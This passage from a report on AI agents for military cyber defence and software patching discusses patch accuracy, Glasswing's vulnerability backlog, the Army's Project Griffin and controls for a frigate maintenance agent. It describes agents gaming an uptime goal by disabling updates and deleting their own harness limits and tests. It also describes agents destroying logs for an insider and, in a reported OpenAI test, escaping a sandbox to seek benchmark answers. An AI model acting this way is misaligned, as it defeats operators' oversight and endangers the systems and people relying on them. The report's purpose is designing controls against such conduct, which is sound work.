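The finalists' own patches also varied in accuracy. Team Atlanta's were correct 83.8% of the time, but two other teams' were correct only 31.7% and 23.3% of the time. Even at Team Atlanta's rate, five patches in a row would all be correct only about 41% of the time, assuming errors were independent. The organisers penalised errors lightly to encourage experiments, so a team whose submissions were half wrong lost only 6% of its score on a task. That is reasonable in a contest but would be a bad rule for patching systems on a ship.

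The more accurate teams tested each patch against several inputs that had triggered the flaw, ran the patched program on large amounts of malformed data, or had a model criticise the patch. One team, Shellphish, made no wrong patches, although Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to which flaws it happened to patch.

Models have improved a lot since then, at least at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Newer models probably write fewer wrong patches too, but progress on fixes is harder to measure. A crash is good evidence of a flaw, but a patch that stops the crash may still be wrong. If the tests cannot detect the error, the patch will pass them regardless of which model wrote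 it.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

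| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The security firms had also confirmed many flaws that were still unreported because Anthropic lacked the staff to report them.

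*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count of 217 flaws marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck produced this count from the status of each entry in Anthropic's public ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Even on that count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

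VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that between early September and early November, Anthropic's count of possible flaws rose by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data, draws the harshest conclusion. Many of the reports were only weeks old, so maintainers had had little time to respond. The figures also omit flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. In May, Anthropic said that the latest release from one partner, Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

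But checking the reports takes a lot of work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that he had assessed 34 by early November and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

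If the Navy ran a similar search on the frigate's software, its engineers could face the same backlog. A useful agent would send them fewer reports, each with an input that reproduces the flaw, a proposed fix and a test that fails without the fix. Even then, a released patch may not be widely installed, as Anthropic notes about its own count.

### What the Army has asked for

In August 2026 the US Army asked companies for agents that would defend its networks automatically, under a pilot programme called Project Griffin. Lawrence reported that the agents would read data from the Army's many network sensors and take seven kinds of action, from placing temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. They would act through existing security programs, such as Microsoft Defender.

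The Army wants an automatic record of everything the agents do. Administrators must be able to set "confidence thresholds", the minimum confidence required before the system takes a given kind of action. They must also have a master kill switch that stops pending actions within seconds, and an undo function that reverses the agents' commands.

These requirements are sensible, but each has limits. If a system takes 1,000 actions a day and is 95% sure of each, it will get about 50 wrong each day, even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. A kill switch that stops pending actions cannot reverse completed ones. An undo command can remove a firewall block, but it cannot deliver the messages that the block stopped, and it may not reach a machine that the agent has just disconnected.

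Lawrence reported that more than 100 companies or teams sent in proposals and that the Army had narrowed them to two by October. Army Cyber Command will run the result.

The command already has its own agents. A small group called Task Force Lexington started building them in April 2026 and trained the first ones in about 45 days. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that by August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the military network every day. General Eubank said people still made every decision about accepting risk. He described agents that analyse computers, manage data and imitate attackers, but did not mention any that install patches.

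When one of these agents makes a mistake, the task force retrains it on the right method. Retraining can have side effects, so the task force needs to repeat its old tests as well as check that the agent no longer makes the mistake.

### How much does speed matter?

Supporters of automatic defence argue that people respond too slowly to attackers who use AI. An Army product manager told Lawrence that the service responds at "the human speed" and needs to respond at "the machine speed". Eubank said in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) that the Army would fall behind if it used AI only to assist people.

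Suppose malware infects one of the frigate's computers and the number of infected machines doubles every minute. If the crew takes ten minutes to approve a response, the malware could infect every computer on the ship, which has fewer than the 1,024 that ten doublings would produce. An agent that blocks the first machine within ten seconds could stop the malware from spreading.

This is a strong argument for letting agents block connections, but a much weaker one for letting them install patches without approval. Even 300 one-minute trials of a patched maintenance agent take five hours, so waiting ten minutes for an officer to approve the patch adds only about 3% to that time. If attackers are already using the flaw, the agent can disconnect the affected tool at once and leave the patch for the officer to approve.

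Approval becomes a bottleneck when there are thousands of patches. The Navy can approve a release once for a hundred identical office computers, rather than separately for each machine, and let agents install it.

### Stanton's objection

General Stanton wants faster patching and more automation, but he said he would not let anyone release an agent on his network without knowing what it was doing. He warned that an agent could make a change nobody understands and cut the circuit to a soldier's radio in a firefight.

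A strict version of this rule would also exclude many ordinary patches, since nobody knows every effect of a large Windows update. However, an ordinary update is the same file for every customer, and the Navy can try it on one ship first. An agent may make up a configuration change on the spot that nobody has tested. Stanton's objection is strongest against agents that do this, and the Army can answer much of it by limiting agents to a list of changes that people have already tried.

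Stanton suggested using digital twins, which are software copies of a network, to forecast the effects of an agent's changes. A twin could show that a new firewall rule blocks the circuit to the radio, but only if the twin included that circuit. Units in the field often change their connections without telling a laboratory.

Automatic rollback is another partial answer. Some routers restore their old settings unless an operator confirms a change within a set time, which is ten minutes by default on Juniper routers. If a bad change disconnects the operator, the router undoes it because no confirmation arrives. Ten minutes without a radio could still be fatal in a firefight. The Army could shorten the timer, but it would be safer to forbid automatic changes to circuits that carry troops' communications.

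### An agent that cleans up the logs

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give two examples of how an agent that handles updates could go wrong. In one, a malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs in the same request. If the frigate had such an agent, a sailor hiding an intrusion could make that request.

The Navy can make the cleanup impossible instead of relying on an instruction in the prompt. It could give the agent a single tool that takes a release number and passes it to the ship's updater. The updater would install only releases signed by the release team and would refuse older versions. The agent would have no tool for editing or deleting files, so the second half of the sailor's request would fail whatever the model produced.

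The harness should also let the agent do only what the person making a request is authorised to do. The agencies recommend cryptographic signatures on authorised commands, so that the harness can check who gave a command and whether anyone has altered it. A sailor without authority over updates could then report a missing patch, but could not command the agent to install it.

Logs need protection even from an agent with few permissions, because an attacker may take over the server it runs on. The server can send each log entry to a second machine that accepts new entries but does not let the agent change old ones. The agencies want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The second machine's disk will eventually fill, so someone other than the agent has to remove old entries on a schedule.

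With these limits, the sailor could no longer use the agent to destroy evidence. But someone with authority over updates could still have the agent install a genuine patch during an operation, when a restart would do the most harm. The updater therefore needs a list of permitted times as well as one of valid signatures, and the agent should not be able to edit either.

### An agent that avoids restarts

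In the agencies' other example, an agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

An AI agent judged only on availability can score better by leaving the frigate's server unpatched and vulnerable. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a single 20-minute restart for patching limits the server's availability to 99.95%. Without patches, it could reach 100%.

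Better measures reduce the problem, but each can leave another loophole. If the Navy changed the measure to exclude planned restarts, the agent might label a crash as a planned restart. If the Navy instead penalised overdue patches, the agent might restart a busy system during an emergency to meet a deadline, or remove a useful program because it has an unpatched flaw.

Denying the agent control over updates it has a reason to avoid is more reliable. The agent may suggest a time for a restart, but only the engineering officer can postpone a patch or turn off the updater. A separate program compares installed versions with the latest signed list and alerts the officer if a patch is overdue. The agent cannot change that program or the list. The agencies also recommend checking an agent's current goals against an approved copy before it acts.

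A test at OpenAI in 2026 showed how far an agent may go to complete a task. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), models given a benchmark of hacking skills broke out of their test environment, partly by finding and using a previously unknown flaw in other software. They then got into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

The test shows that a capable model may be able to defeat a barrier that depends on flawless software, so the frigate's log machine and updater should run on separate hardware, with as few connections to the agent's server as possible. The test does not measure how often a maintenance agent would do anything similar, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour and the task itself involved hacking.

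### Who approves, and who tests?

The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on an action with moderate consequences, and a person to approve it as well if the stakes are high. A second agent can catch simple mistakes. But if both agents use the same model and read the same malicious text, an attacker may fool both at once. The approving agent should therefore see only the test results and the signed description of the update, not the conversation that led to the request.

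People also stop reading requests if they get too many, so the Navy should send the engineering officer requests only for changes that restart important equipment or that the crew cannot easily reverse.

The same separation helps with testing. An agent that misunderstands the program when it writes a patch may make the same mistake when it writes the tests. The contractor could have one agent write the fix and another, which hasn't seen the fix, write tests from the original report of the flaw. An engineer would then review both. The Pentagon's rules already require a person to approve AI-written changes to security-critical code.

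Before the patch reaches the frigate, an agent can install it on a copy of the ship's server and run the tests there. During the real installation, a small program outside the agent should check for failures, such as the parts database not responding, and restore the old version if one occurs. If the agent decided when to roll back, a faulty patch could impair the agent's ability to detect the fault.

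### Agents that update themselves

An update agent is software, so its harness and model need updates too. If the agent installs those updates itself, it checks the result with the software it just changed.

Suppose the frigate's maintenance agent can edit its own harness, and the crew complains that the harness's limit of ten blocks reasonable orders for twelve bearings. The easiest way to stop the complaints is to delete the limit. If the agent also maintains the tests, it may delete the test for that limit as out of date. Every remaining test would then pass, although the ship would have lost a safeguard against much larger orders.

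Small changes can also add up. If each update has an independent 1% chance of weakening a limit without anyone noticing, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 updates is about 18%. A gradual change would be hard to see if testers compared each version only with the one before it, so they should also compare each version with the one the authorizing official approved.

Attestation, which the agencies recommend for agents, can detect an unauthorised change. If the frigate's agent altered its harness, it would lose access to the parts database at its next check. This works only if the agent cannot edit the key server's list of approved versions.

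Changes to the model are even harder to check, because nobody can review new weights the way they would review an edited harness. If the frigate's agent kept learning on board, as Kott and colleagues' design for NATO allowed, each ship could end up with a different model, and the results of tests done ashore would no longer apply to any of them.

The agent could still do much of the preparation. It could collect examples of its mistakes, propose a change to the harness, or train a candidate model on a separate machine. Engineers ashore would decide what to test and what counts as passing, and the release team would sign the new version with keys that no agent can use. A small program outside the agent would install the new version and keep the old one ready to restore.

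That program may have flaws too, but it can be much simpler than the agent, so it is easier to check and should need fewer patches. The crew can install those by hand.

### What to delegate

Risk depends on the particular system, but a reasonable division for the frigate would be:

| Decision | Who makes it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flaws and draft fixes | Agent | It works on a copy, and people check its findings before acting on them |
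| Accept a fix to security-critical code | Engineer | The engineer sees the tests and knows who or what wrote them |
| Block a suspicious connection | Agent | The block expires, and the connection is not one that the mission depends on |
| Install a routine signed patch | Agent | Other machines have run it safely, and the restart falls within an agreed window |
| Restart a mission system outside that window | Captain or a named deputy | They know what the restart will interrupt |
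| Postpone a patch | Engineering officer | The officer records a reason and a new date |
| Roll back a failed installation | Separate program | Engineers have tested the trigger and the old version |
| Delete logs or widen the agent's permissions | Authorised person | The agent can ask but cannot carry it out |
| Change the agent's harness or model | Release team ashore | The new version has passed a full evaluation |

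The division might change during a war. The Army is considering a "risk continuum", under which human involvement could vary with the situation, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. For example, a captain facing thousands of intrusion attempts might let the agent block connections that would normally need approval.

The agencies want designers or operators to decide when a person must approve an action, so the agent should not be able to switch itself into the mode that lets it act without approval. The captain could turn that mode on for six hours at a time, with a list of circuits that the agent still may not touch. Updates to the agent's own model can wait until the ship is back in contact, because a crew under attack has no time to test them.
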